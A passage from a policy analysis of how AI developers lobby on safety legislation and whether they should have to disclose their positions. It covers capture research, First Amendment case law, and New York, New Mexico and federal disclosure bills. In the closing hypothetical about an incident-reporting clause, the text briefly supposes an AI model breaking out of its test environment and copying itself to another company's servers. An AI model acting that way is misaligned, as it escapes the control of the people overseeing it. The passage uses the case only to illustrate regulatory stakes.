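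Most of the experts doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence. One, from a think tank in the EU, thought that making lobbyists' meetings with officials public would help only slightly. Another, from an American think tank, was more positive and cited two US laws as effective and strictly enforced: the Lobbying Disclosure Act and the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who represent foreign governments and other foreign interests. This overstates how strictly the Lobbying Disclosure Act is enforced, given how many failures to file Congress has referred to the Justice Department. That Act also doesn't cover positions, so its success would be weak evidence that position disclosure would work.

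### Evidence in public comments

Some researchers worry about information capture, in which companies gain control over regulation by supplying more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in comments to US federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the files in which agencies gather responses to a proposed rule or a request for information about AI. After they removed form letters, very short comments and unsuitable files, 2,664 remained. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, then compared commenters while holding comment length constant.

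Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, though more than individuals did. For a comment of average length, the statistical model predicts about four citations from a business, nearly seven from a trade association and more than nine from a university or civil society group. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

So companies do not appear to be overwhelming agencies with references, at least in public. But the number of citations is an imperfect measure of evidence. If a developer describes its own unpublished test of whether a model can help make a weapon, officials may learn more from that than from ten journal articles, but it wouldn't add to the count. The researchers also didn't record which side a comment took or whether the agency changed its rule as a result.

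Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal case. That would fit the debate over New York's RAISE Act, where associations with ties to Google and Meta made the public arguments. It is another reason to apply a disclosure rule to associations as well as developers.

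The study couldn't cover the documents companies give officials in private. If developers had to publish those documents, researchers could compare them with the public comments and see whether companies save their best evidence, or their least reliable claims, for officials who can't easily check them.

### The steps between a filing and a better law

Position disclosure can reduce capture only if four things happen in order. The company has to file truthfully, and someone who cares has to read the filing in time. The disclosure then has to hurt the company, for example through hostile news coverage or the loss of a legislator's trust. Finally, either the company has to change its request or legislators have to change their decision. Even if each step succeeded 70 percent of the time once the previous one had, the whole sequence would succeed only about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).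 The 70 percent is made up, but the calculation shows why a rule that depends on several moderately weak steps might achieve little.

Disclosure may also deter a company from making an embarrassing request if it expects people to read its filing. This could be the most valuable effect of disclosure, but it would be very hard to measure because the register would contain only the milder request the company made instead.

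*The Semisovereign Lobbyists* (Strickland, 2014), a master's thesis on state lobbying laws between 1990 and 2012, found that broader definitions of lobbying led more groups to register. This suggests that the federal 20 percent test keeps some organisations out of the register, though it doesn't show that those that do register report truthfully.

A truthful filing may also be uninformative. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* describes "constructive lobbying", in which a lobbyist who opposes a bill as written offers to help a legislator pass a modified version. The offer reassures legislators who might otherwise distrust the lobbyist's motives and information. In Colorado, the lobbyist could honestly file this work as "amending". If constructive lobbying is often more effective than open opposition, companies may be filing some of their most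 successful lobbying under the label that reveals least about their aims.

Legislators may also want the information. Before Colorado shortened its deadlines, a legislator named Becker complained to The Colorado Sun that members often didn't know what lobbyists were working on, because the state's website was "not real time". A committee chair who learned that a developer opposed a bill could ask why before the hearing.

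Climate advocates in Rhode Island learned how valuable lobbying information is when they repeatedly failed, between 2015 and 2020, to pass a carbon price. A 2017 version of the bill would have charged $15 per ton and returned three-quarters of the money to residents. The governor liked the concept and Democrats controlled the legislature, but the bill never got out of committee. "I realized we really didn't understand who we were up against," Brown University professor J. Timmons Roberts said in the Inside Climate News article *With States Leading on Climate Policy, New Tools Peer Into Lobbying*.

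Roberts's students asked committee after committee for records of who had testified. Some committees had never kept any. The students spent hours scanning the records that did exist, and Roberts said that even a simple list of the groups that had testified against climate bills was valuable to campaigners. The project grew into the CHORUS database. People will evidently read such records, but in this case some bills had already failed by the time they got them.

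The database has since helped identify oil, gas and electricity companies among the supporters of a 2021 Texas law that restricted the state's business with financial firms that "boycott energy companies". Another 17 states have passed similar laws, but only three published enough lobbying information to be included in the database. Campaigners who want to know who backed an AI bill in several states would have the same problem.

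The best AI example of publicity changing a company's lobbying request is Anthropic's draft federal bill. After the text leaked, criticism led the company to promise to rewrite the preemption clause. But the critics had the full text, and the story was news partly because it was a leak. A quarterly entry that read "support federal AI legislation" would not have revealed the clause, and a routine filing might not have attracted much attention.

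Investors have also pressed oil companies to publish reviews of whether their trade associations' lobbying matches their own climate policies. Shell published one in 2019 and left an American refiners' association because they disagreed about climate policy, but it stayed in nine other associations with which it partly disagreed. The review evidently had some effect on Shell, but leaving an association doesn't necessarily change what the association lobbies for. An AI developer might leave a small association and stay in the influential ones.

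### Does lobbying change what legislatures do?

Disclosure matters more if lobbying affects laws. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used the lobbying positions that organisations must report in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin to study what happened to bills. Lobbying predicted the outcomes, and opposition was a better predictor than support. Lobbying also strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but they found no sign that it won committee members' votes.

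The finding is consistent with the Rhode Island bill's death in committee, and it suggests that the timing of disclosure is crucial. If opponents succeed mainly by keeping bills from being considered, a filing that appears just before the final vote will come too late for most of the bills they stop. Colorado's 72-hour updates could reveal that kind of opposition, but the federal LD-2 report usually can't.

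Butler and Miller's results don't prove that lobbyists' opposition causes bills to fail, because lobbyists may choose to oppose bills they know are already unpopular. All three states also had position disclosure, so disclosure didn't eliminate whatever influence lobbyists had there. A study of only these states can't show whether that influence would have been greater without disclosure.

Field experiments avoid the first problem because researchers randomly choose which legislators a lobbyist contacts. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, used four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures to test whether lobbyists' policy expertise influences legislators, and found no effect. An earlier experiment by Christian Grose and colleagues found that lobbyists could change legislators' positions by taking an aide to dinner, but not by talking to the aide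 in the capitol.

The null result is good evidence against the idea that a lobbyist's facts usually persuade legislators. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a call from the head of OpenAI or Anthropic may have more influence than a briefing from an ordinary lobbyist. If dinners work better than briefings, a rule that requires companies to publish only their papers would miss some of their most persuasive lobbying. A rule that also covered spoken requests would capture more of it, if someone reported those requests accurately.

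Agencies don't always do what commenters ask. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time, and they often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. The number of requests a developer publishes would therefore be a poor measure of its influence, and someone would have to check which ones succeeded.

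### States with stricter lobbying laws

The most direct test of lobbying rules is Flavin (2015), *Lobbying Regulations and Political Equality in the American States*. Flavin used national surveys from 2000, 2004 and 2008 to place people's political views and their state's policies on the same scale, and treated a smaller distance between the two as better representation. Across the country, policy was closer to the views of richer people. He then ranked the states by how strongly income was related to this distance and compared the ranking with an index of how strictly each state regulated lobbyists.

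States with stricter lobbying rules represented rich and poor people more equally. In his own summary, *Citizens opinions are represented more equally by elected officials in states* (2014), Flavin reports that stricter rules had a larger effect than more competitive elections or fewer for-profit interest groups. This is encouraging because political scientists often use those two factors to explain why some states represent people more equally than others.

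The link between strict lobbying rules and equal representation of rich and poor people is only a correlation across 50 states. Voters who care about political equality may elect legislators who both regulate lobbyists strictly and listen to poorer people, in which case the lobbying rules might have little effect. The index of lobbying rules also combines disclosure with other measures, such as registration requirements and bans on certain activities, and the bans may account for most of any effect. And a state could represent rich and poor people equally on a left-right scale while letting an AI company rewrite a technical clause that neither group had heard of.

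### What disclosure could reach

Position disclosure would help most with advocacy, a method that came up in 13 of Wei and colleagues' interviews. It would show when a company had opposed a safety bill it seemed to welcome, and researchers could test claims of corrosive capture against a record of who took which side. Regulators would need request disclosure to detect a company that supported a law while asking for its main duties to be removed, or that asked for a threshold or technical standard only it could meet.

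Neither would do much about agenda-setting, which came up in even more of the interviews. If developers have convinced legislators that any strict rule would hand victory to China, legislators will write a weak bill without being asked. Wei and colleagues suggest giving groups outside the industry more access before anyone drafts a proposal. Requiring publication of the papers that companies give officials would help a little, since critics could then answer the argument.

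A lobbying register would also leave academic capture mostly hidden, because publishing an article is not lobbying. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that an article urging caution about highly committal AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had business affiliations that it didn't list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The affiliations don't show that its argument was wrong, but a legislator who relied on it would probably have wanted to know about them. Journals could ask authors to list who pays them, and legislative committees could ask the same of witnesses.

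A register would only partly counter information management. It can't reveal a test result that a developer never gave to anyone. But if a developer gives officials only its favourable results, publishing what it submitted would let outside researchers notice what was missing. Safety laws that require developers to report incidents and publish risk assessments address the problem more directly, which is one reason developers' requests about those clauses deserve close attention.

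## Constitutional limits on compelled lobbying disclosure in the United States

US courts would probably uphold a law that required lobbyists to report whether they support or oppose a named bill. It is harder to predict how courts would treat a duty to publish letters to officials, and they could easily strike down a duty to explain the reasons for a position. These are inferences from cases about other kinds of disclosure, because no court appears to have ruled on a modern position-disclosure law.

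### The rights and the tests

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and the right to petition the government. Lobbying involves both, and companies as well as individuals have these rights. A law that forces someone to speak can violate the Amendment, just as a ban on speaking can. Disclosure can also make people afraid to speak. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence after their membership became known.

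The outcome of a challenge to a disclosure law often depends on which test the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests for compelled speech. Courts use a fourth, exacting scrutiny, for laws that make people disclose their political activity or associations.

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the government must show |
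|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of non-commercial speech | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Exacting scrutiny | Disclosure of political activity and associations | An important interest, a substantial relation between it and the disclosure, and narrow tailoring |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
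| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial statements about goods and services | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without undue burden |

Suppose a state requires a company to report that it opposes a bill. Under exacting scrutiny, the state would have to show that legislators and voters have an important reason to know this, that the report would give them this information, and that the law doesn't demand much more than they need. The state would not have to prove that its rule was the least restrictive one possible.

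### Cases about lobbying and elections

The main precedent on lobbying is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Harriss* (1954). The government had charged a Texas corporation and several individuals under the 1946 lobbying law over campaigns to raise farm prices through legislation. The Court upheld the law's registration and reporting duties by five votes to three. It reasoned that members of Congress cannot investigate every pressure on them, and that without disclosure, special interests might succeed by "masquerading as proponents of the public weal".

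In *Harriss*, the Court first narrowed the law to people who raise money mainly to influence legislation through direct communication with Congress, including letter campaigns they organise. A rule that also covered a developer's advertising to the public would therefore go beyond what the Court approved.

The 1946 law required lobbyists to report the legislation they were "employed to support or oppose". This is close to position disclosure, although a lobbyist might have argued that it was enough to list the bills without stating a position on each. The Court upheld the section containing this phrase but never discussed the phrase itself. It described Congress as wanting to know only "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". Supporters of position disclosure can therefore cite the law the Court upheld, although the Court's narrower description of that law helps opponents.

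*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) struck down limits on companies' election spending, but eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules. These required anyone who spent more than $10,000 a year on certain broadcast political advertisements to report the spending and some of their donors. The Court reasoned that disclosure does not prevent anyone from speaking and helps voters judge a message by who paid for it. It added that Congress may require lobbyists to register even though it cannot ban lobbying.

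The most useful modern case is the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009). The association challenged the federal rule requiring lobbying groups to name the member organisations that help fund and plan their lobbying. It had more than 11,000 corporate members, kept its membership list confidential, and argued that companies would stop taking part if their involvement could become public.

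The court upheld the rule and said it would survive even strict scrutiny. It found that the public has a compelling interest in knowing who is trying to influence the law, and that the rule served this interest without restricting what anyone said. It did not require Congress to produce studies showing that disclosure works, because it treated the belief that good government needs transparency as a value judgment.

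The association also feared boycotts and violence, but its evidence was five newspaper articles and a lawsuit, none of which showed that a member had suffered because of the association's lobbying. An organisation with better evidence could win an exemption for itself, as the NAACP did. Anthropic might have a stronger claim than most companies, since it was in a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 and government export controls later shut down two of its models. But it would have to show a reasonable probability that disclosing its lobbying positions would lead to reprisals.

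### Two losses for California

In the Supreme Court case *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), two charities challenged California's demand for the names and addresses of their major donors. The state said it needed the names to investigate fraud and promised to keep them confidential. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and nearly all had to supply a donor list.

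The Court struck down the requirement for every charity because it was not narrowly tailored. The trial judge had found no case in which collecting the lists in advance had helped an investigation, and the state had not considered alternatives such as asking for a list once it suspected wrongdoing. The state had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential lists on its website.

The justices in the majority disagreed about which test to apply. According to the ABA Journal's *Donor disclosure requirement violates First Amendment rights of association, SCOTUS rules*, Chief Justice Roberts would apply exacting scrutiny to all compelled disclosure, Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, and Justice Alito was not ready to choose one standard for every case. The test for a new lobbying rule is therefore unsettled, though the D.C. Circuit's reasoning should help defend it under either standard.

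A legislature should be careful about the purpose it gives for requiring developers to disclose their lobbying positions. Publishing those positions directly informs the public about lobbying. But if the legislature claims that disclosure prevents regulatory capture, a judge may ask for evidence that research doesn't yet provide.

The best recent precedent for opponents of disclosure is the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech and misinformation, and what they did about each. X, formerly Twitter, challenged this requirement, and the court held that it was probably unconstitutional and ordered it temporarily blocked.

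The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports would reveal companies' views on contentious political questions, in categories chosen by the state. The judges wrote that a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind". California argued that companies only had to report policies they already had, but the court did not think this made the reports commercial speech.

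### New rulings on AI and climate disclosure

The first major test of a compelled AI disclosure is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people compare AI models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

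The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting transparency, argues that users need such information both as consumers and as citizens. Only the consumer argument fits the commercial speech cases well. Customers would learn very little about whether ChatGPT will suit them from OpenAI's position on an audit bill. Even if California wins, a lobbying rule would therefore have to rest mainly on *Harriss* and the D.C. Circuit's decision.

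In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit also ruled on California's climate reporting requirements. It allowed the state to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The ruling is consistent with Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice to ask companies for facts rather than judgments, since a company can measure its own emissions more easily than it can predict its financial risks.

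### Which disclosures are safest?

| What the company must do | Best legal support | Main weakness | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report its side on a named bill | The 1946 law upheld in *Harriss* | It reveals a political opinion | Probably valid |
| Publish documents it sent to officials | The public's interest in knowing who influences the law | It covers much more speech than a label does | Uncertain |
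| Explain its reasons | A few cases about business disclosures | *X Corp.* | Probably invalid, at least in the Ninth Circuit |

Reporting a side is safest because the filing is short, close to what the 1946 law required, and useful to legislators deciding how to vote. Lobbyists have also already chosen to tell the government what they think. A developer could reply that "support" or "oppose" is exactly the kind of political opinion that the Ninth Circuit protected in *X Corp.*, and that *Harriss* concerned identities and money. This is a serious argument, and no court has resolved it. I would still expect the rule to survive, because lobbying disclosure protects legislators' ability to judge the pressure on them, an interest that was absent from *X Corp.*

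Requiring companies to label their lobbying positions could weaken a state's constitutional defense of a disclosure rule if the labels forced companies to misdescribe those positions. For example, Anthropic's August 2024 letter on California's SB 1047 fit none of the four labels in New York's pending bill. A company should be able to report that it has taken no side, or describe its position in its own words. The rule should also cover only positions the company has communicated to officials, so that no company has to form an opinion just to report one.

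Publishing documents avoids the problem with labels, because the words are the company's own. In *X Corp.* the judges suggested that California might ask platforms for a sample of removed posts without an explanation, though they did not say that such a law would be valid. But a duty to publish every email would be much broader than the "modicum of information" in *Harriss*, and it might deter a company from raising a sensitive problem with a legislator. A court would probably be more receptive to a duty limited to proposed amendments and the main position papers on a bill.

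Legislatures could publish the letters they receive from companies instead of requiring the companies to publish them. The companies would not have to say anything new, but the First Amendment could still apply. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Supreme Court applied exacting scrutiny to Washington State's release of the names of people who had signed a referendum petition, and upheld disclosure of such petitions in general.

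A duty to explain one's reasons is the riskiest because it requires a new statement about a political question, and a company might have several reasons or disagree internally about them. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that a court applied *Zauderer* review to a federal rule requiring companies to explain why they bought back their own shares. That gives some support for compelling companies to state their reasons, but the rule concerned financial transactions, not opinions on AI safety bills. Publishing a company's letters would reveal many of its reasons anyway.

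The result could also depend on where someone sues. *X Corp.* binds federal trial courts in California and eight other western states, including Montana, where lobbyists already report their positions. A challenge to a federal rule could well go to the D.C. Circuit, whose precedent is much more favorable to disclosure requirements.

### A rule for AI developers alone

Frontier developers could also argue that a law applying only to them unfairly singled them out. If OpenAI had to report its opposition to an audit bill, but an advocacy group, an insurer and a union lobbying on the same bill did not, the state would have trouble explaining why legislators needed to know only OpenAI's side. The law would depend on both the speaker and the subject, which could lead a court to apply strict scrutiny.

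The D.C. Circuit touched on this problem when the manufacturers' association proposed limiting the federal rule to groups that had registered recently. The court said that covering fewer groups would not make the rule less restrictive for First Amendment purposes, and might unlawfully discriminate against new voices by burdening them more than established ones. The court did not have to decide the point, and frontier developers are not obscure newcomers. Still, its warning applies to any legislature that assumes a narrower group of filers is always safer.

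The state could defend singling out AI developers by pointing to their technical knowledge and the severe harms their models might cause. The same D.C. Circuit opinion allows Congress to address a problem step by step. These are decent reasons to regulate AI models differently from other products, but weaker reasons to treat the companies' political speech differently, because a trade association can ask for the same amendment as its members. No court has ruled on a position-disclosure law that applies only to AI developers.

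Covering all lobbyists largely avoids this objection, but it brings in groups that might face threats that Google would not. The Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *United Migrant Opportunity Services/UMOS Inc*, for example, lists that organisation as "Against" a bill on sheriffs' help with federal immigration enforcement. Smith's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* describes how activists used campaign finance reports in 2008 to send warning letters to nearly 10,000 conservative donors. A lobbying register mostly names organisations and professionals rather than individual donors, but a general rule would still need exemptions for groups that can show a real danger. With those exemptions, it would be easier to defend than a rule for developers alone.

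### Secrets and candid advice

A position label reveals no trade secrets, but a letter might, for example if a developer argues against a testing deadline by describing an unreleased model. In its challenge to AB 2013, xAI argues that forced disclosure takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

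The argument would be weaker against a lobbying rule, because a company can choose what to put in a letter to a senator, whereas AB 2013 requires it to disclose information about data it has already used. But if developers respond to a lobbying rule by leaving technical details out of their letters, legislators will know less about the models they are regulating. Letting companies redact genuine secrets would reduce this problem, provided they could not redact the amendment they wanted.

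Security-sensitive information needs separate treatment. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* excludes communications that a lobbyist could not report without revealing legally protected information. This exclusion should cover classified material, but it might not cover an unclassified description of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack, even though publishing that description could be dangerous. The public could learn that a company wanted a longer testing period without seeing the description.

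Officials also need frank answers. An engineer might tell a Senate aide privately that a proposed safety test is easy to cheat, but refuse to say so in a published document. US federal law, like German law, already protects some of this advice by exempting written answers to an official's request for specific information from disclosure. If such an answer also asked the senator to delete the testing clause, that part would be the company's own request, and the case for keeping it private would be much weaker.

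## Proposals for position disclosure and how a rule for AI developers would work

New York and New Mexico have both come close to requiring lobbyists to report their positions, and a bill in Congress would have made lobbyists publish nearly everything they sent to officials. Neither these proposals nor any other prominent bill is limited to AI developers. The most useful rule for AI safety legislation would probably fall between the state and federal proposals, requiring lobbyists to report which clause they wanted to change, and how, within a few days of asking for the change.

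### New York's bill

Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the legislative law* (2026), lobbyists would choose one of four labels for each bill or regulation they worked on. A company that chose the fourth, "in opposition absent proposed amendments", would indicate that it might drop its opposition if the proposed amendments were made. Reinvent Albany paraphrases this label as opposition "with proposed amendments", but the actual wording is closer to California's "oppose unless amended".

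For executive orders, the bill would instead have lobbyists report whether they had lobbied on an order's adoption, modification or rescission, but not which side they took. A developer that wanted the governor to rescind an AI order and a charity that wanted it kept could both report "rescission".

Lobbyists would have to list the items they lobbied on in a budget bill, but they would not have to identify a clause in an ordinary bill. Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026) points out that the state's budget bills are hundreds of pages long, so a bill number reveals little. The same is true of long AI bills, such as the Great American AI Act, whose draft had 269 pages.

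The labels would also arrive late. New York lobbyists report every two months and their clients twice a year, and the bill would not change that schedule. The legislature usually finishes in June, so the public might not see a position taken in the last weeks of the session until July.

In September 2025, New York's ethics commission suggested that lobbyists report their positions and the time they spend on each bill. In *Testimony to New York State Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government*, Reinvent Albany's policy adviser ranked position reporting among the five most important changes (Fauss, 2025). She expected lobbyists to object to the time records, although her group already keeps them. Citizens Union (2025), another watchdog, also supported position reporting and wanted lobbyists to be able to report "some other position", an option the Senate's bill lacks.

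Opponents say the state could not enforce the requirement, and they have a point about penalties. The commission can currently fine lobbyists only for late filings, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Ethics Commission Considers Expanding Lobbying Regulations and Campaign Finance Restrictions* (2025), and the bill adds no penalty for choosing a false label.

The bill passed only the Senate, according to Reinvent Albany's *Statement on 2026 NYS Legislative Session and Transparency, Accountability, Corporate Subsidy Bills* (2026). A separate bill requiring lobbyists to file electronically passed both houses. Unless the Assembly acts before the two-year session ends in December 2026, supporters of position reporting will have to start again with a new bill.

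### New Mexico's veto

New Mexico's legislature passed a faster version, *HB 143*, in 2025. It would have required lobbyists or their employers to report their position within 48 hours of starting to lobby on a bill, and again whenever that position changed. The requirement would have covered lobbying before a bill was introduced. The legislature would have linked to the reports from each bill's web page, so people reading an AI safety bill could have found the lobbyists' positions on it.

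In the Albuquerque Journal's *One signature away from becoming law, lobbyists worry over reporting bill*, J.D. Bullington, a lobbyist with more than 20 clients, predicted a "logistical nightmare" for the offices handling the reports. He preferred a single report at the end of the session, and another lobbyist, Charlie Marquez, suggested one every 30 days. Neither schedule would help legislators much, since New Mexico's 2026 session lasted only 30 days. According to a staff analysis by the New Mexico Legislature, the original bill required a report only before the session ended. A House committee then shortened the deadline to 48 hours.

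That deadline was one reason the bill failed. In *House Executive Message No. 21*, Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham (2025) supported the bill's intent but called the deadline onerous because it ran through weekends and holidays. She also asked what would count as a change of position. If a client supported a bill but disliked a provision that a committee had just added, would its lobbyist have to file again?

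Both problems have simple solutions. The deadline could count only business days, and the law could define a change of position as a move from one label to another. The client in the governor's hypothetical would then have changed position, from "in support" to "in support with proposed amendments". But the sponsors' next bill, the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 164* (2026), kept the 48-hour deadline and still did not define a change. Lawmakers adjourned in February 2026 without advancing any lobbyist-reporting bill, according to LobbyComply Blog's *New Mexico Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2026).

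### Federal bills

Senator Elizabeth Warren's anti-corruption bill of 2020 went much further. A summary from the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Anti-Corruption & Public Integrity Act of 2020* (2020) promised "radical transparency" about lobbying in Washington. The text published by the U.S. Congress would have required lobbyists to:

- list, when they registered, each action they had requested or would request from officials;
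- report the date, subject and participants of every lobbying meeting, phone call and email;
- attach a copy of every document they gave to an official while lobbying.

The bill has no field for support or opposition, but the documents would usually have shown a company's position. Conversations are a bigger gap, because a company would have had to log a phone call's subject but not what its lobbyist asked for. The quarterly report required a statement of the request only for outside firms the registrant had hired. A developer's own lobbyist could have registered in January, asked a senator in June to delete an audit clause, and reported only a call about "AI auditing".

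Warren's bill would probably have covered the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, though disclosure might have come late. Anthropic last edited the draft on 29 September. If it had shared that version before the quarter ended, the present deadline for lobbying reports would have been 20 October, four days after Politico published the text. If it had first shared that version in October, disclosure might not have come until January.

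Congress did not enact the bill, and more recent federal proposals are narrower. Representative Ramirez introduced the U.S. Congress' *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act* (2026) to extend the lobbying law to more people and activities. In December 2025 the Senate passed two bills about foreign influence, neither of which would require OpenAI or Meta to disclose what they wanted from an AI bill. U.S. Congress' *S. 856* (2025) would make lobbyists name foreign governments that help direct their work, and U.S. Congress' *S. 865* (2025) would make them state whether they rely on an exemption from registering as foreign agents.

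### What companies could do voluntarily

A developer could post every letter, proposed amendment and draft bill on the day it sends them to officials. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of their letters, but they choose which ones. A company that publishes everything gives its critics more material than a rival that publishes nothing, which is a good reason for a rule that applies to all developers.

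Shareholders have also repeatedly asked Alphabet, Meta and Amazon to disclose more about their lobbying. Their resolutions usually seek a report on lobbying policies, payments to trade associations and the board's oversight, so even one that passes might not reveal a company's position on any bill. The votes are normally advisory. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's founders hold a narrow majority of the votes at their company, so a resolution can lose even if most outside investors support it. Amazon has no class of shares with extra votes, so its results are a better measure of investors' views.

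Outside groups can put pressure on companies too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One indicator tracks how companies try to influence safety laws, using evidence such as public statements, testimony and the positions of their trade associations. The institute collected evidence until 3 June and gave it to seven experts, who graded the companies in each area they reviewed.

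| Company | Grade for information sharing | Evidence on Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | B- | Endorsed it |
| Google DeepMind | B- | A trade association to which Google belongs opposed it |
| Meta | D+ | The same association, which Meta also belongs to, opposed it |
| xAI | D | No public stance |

These grades cover more than lobbying. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing area, along with others such as whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, and each expert decided how much weight to give it. One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns on AI bills, although the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest.

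The institute concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. The conclusion about xAI must rest mainly on commercial conduct, because the only position on a safety bill the institute found for xAI was Elon Musk's post supporting SB 1047.

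The index depends mostly on public information, so it can't include private requests unless someone reveals them. The institute also surveys companies about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices, but not about lobbying. It could ask them for their position on each major safety bill and copies of any amendments they proposed. Some would probably refuse, since only five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey.

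### The parts of a workable rule

The rule below combines ideas from these proposals and from existing registers. The dollar amounts and percentages are only illustrations.

| Part | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Who files | Every registered lobbying client reports its side. Clients that spend $50,000 or more a quarter on lobbying also report the clause and the change they want. |
| What triggers a report | The first time anyone acting for the client gives an official its position or asks for a change, including before a bill exists |
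| Fields | Bill and version, side, clause, change sought, date, and the office contacted |
| Documents | Proposed amendments and draft bills, but not every email |
| Deadline | Two business days, or the same day once a vote is on the calendar |
| Updates | A new report when the side changes or the client adds or drops a request |
| Trade associations | They file their own position and name the members that helped plan the lobbying on that bill |
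| Exemptions | Genuine trade secrets, dangerous technical details, factual answers to officials' questions, and groups facing a real threat of reprisals |
| Audit | A yearly random sample, checked against letters, call notes and officials' calendars |
| Penalty | For late reports, 1 percent of the quarter's lobbying spending per business day; larger fines for deliberate falsehoods |

Applying the rule to every lobbying client avoids much of the constitutional difficulty with a rule for AI developers alone. The spending threshold spares small groups most of the work, but it would also exempt some important groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google, Meta and Amazon, reported spending only about $30,000 a quarter on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025. The fuller duty should therefore cover any association whose lobbying a company above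 the threshold helps plan or fund. Warren's bill similarly defined "corporate lobbyist" to include people working for business associations with at least one for-profit member.

The duty to disclose should not depend on what share of their time an employee spends lobbying. If the head of an AI company phones a senator once to ask for an exemption, the public has as much reason to know as if a full-time lobbyist had called. Warren's bill would have dropped the 20 percent test but still exempted people who lobbied for less than eight hours or had very little lobbying income or spending. The Sunlight Foundation's *Enact the Lobbyist Disclosure Enhancement Act* supported an older proposal to require registration after two contacts. Under either proposal, the company should report the executive's call even if it doesn't register the executive as a lobbyist.

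A deadline of two business days seems manageable. US super PACs already have to report large items of election spending at least that quickly, and a lobbyist who has just asked for a change knows what it was. Uploading a proposed amendment adds little time unless it needs redaction.

Fines should be high enough to matter to a company with a large lobbying budget. In Colorado, the fine for a report 30 business days late would be about $1,200. If the penalty were instead 1 percent of the quarter's lobbying spending for each day of delay, OpenAI would have owed $12,000 a day in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent $1.2 million on federal lobbying. A charity that spent $20,000 would have owed $200 a day.

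### One request at three levels of disclosure

Suppose Company A supports most of the imaginary Bill 210 but wants to narrow the bill's requirement that developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It asks a committee's lawyer to limit the requirement to incidents that have already injured someone or caused at least $1 million of damage. Developers would then not have to report that a model had broken out of its test environment and copied itself to another company's servers, if no one was injured and the damage was below $1 million.

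| Field | Side only | Side, clause and change | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and version | Bill 210, amended 3 March | Bill 210, amended 3 March | Bill 210, amended 3 March |
| Side | In support with proposed amendments | In support with proposed amendments | In support with proposed amendments |
| Clause | | Section 4(a), incident reporting | Section 4(a), incident reporting |
| Change sought | | Cover only incidents that caused injury or at least $1 million of damage | Cover only incidents that caused injury or at least $1 million of damage |
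| Contact | | 10 March, technology committee staff | 10 March, technology committee staff |
| Attachment | | | Two-page letter with a new definition of "serious safety incident" |

If the form stated only whether a developer supported or opposed an AI safety bill, readers would learn that the developer broadly supported it. They would not learn that its amendment would exempt many near misses, which would probably surprise most of them. If the form also named the clause and the requested change, readers could see the exemption, and an engineer or a rival company could respond before the committee voted.

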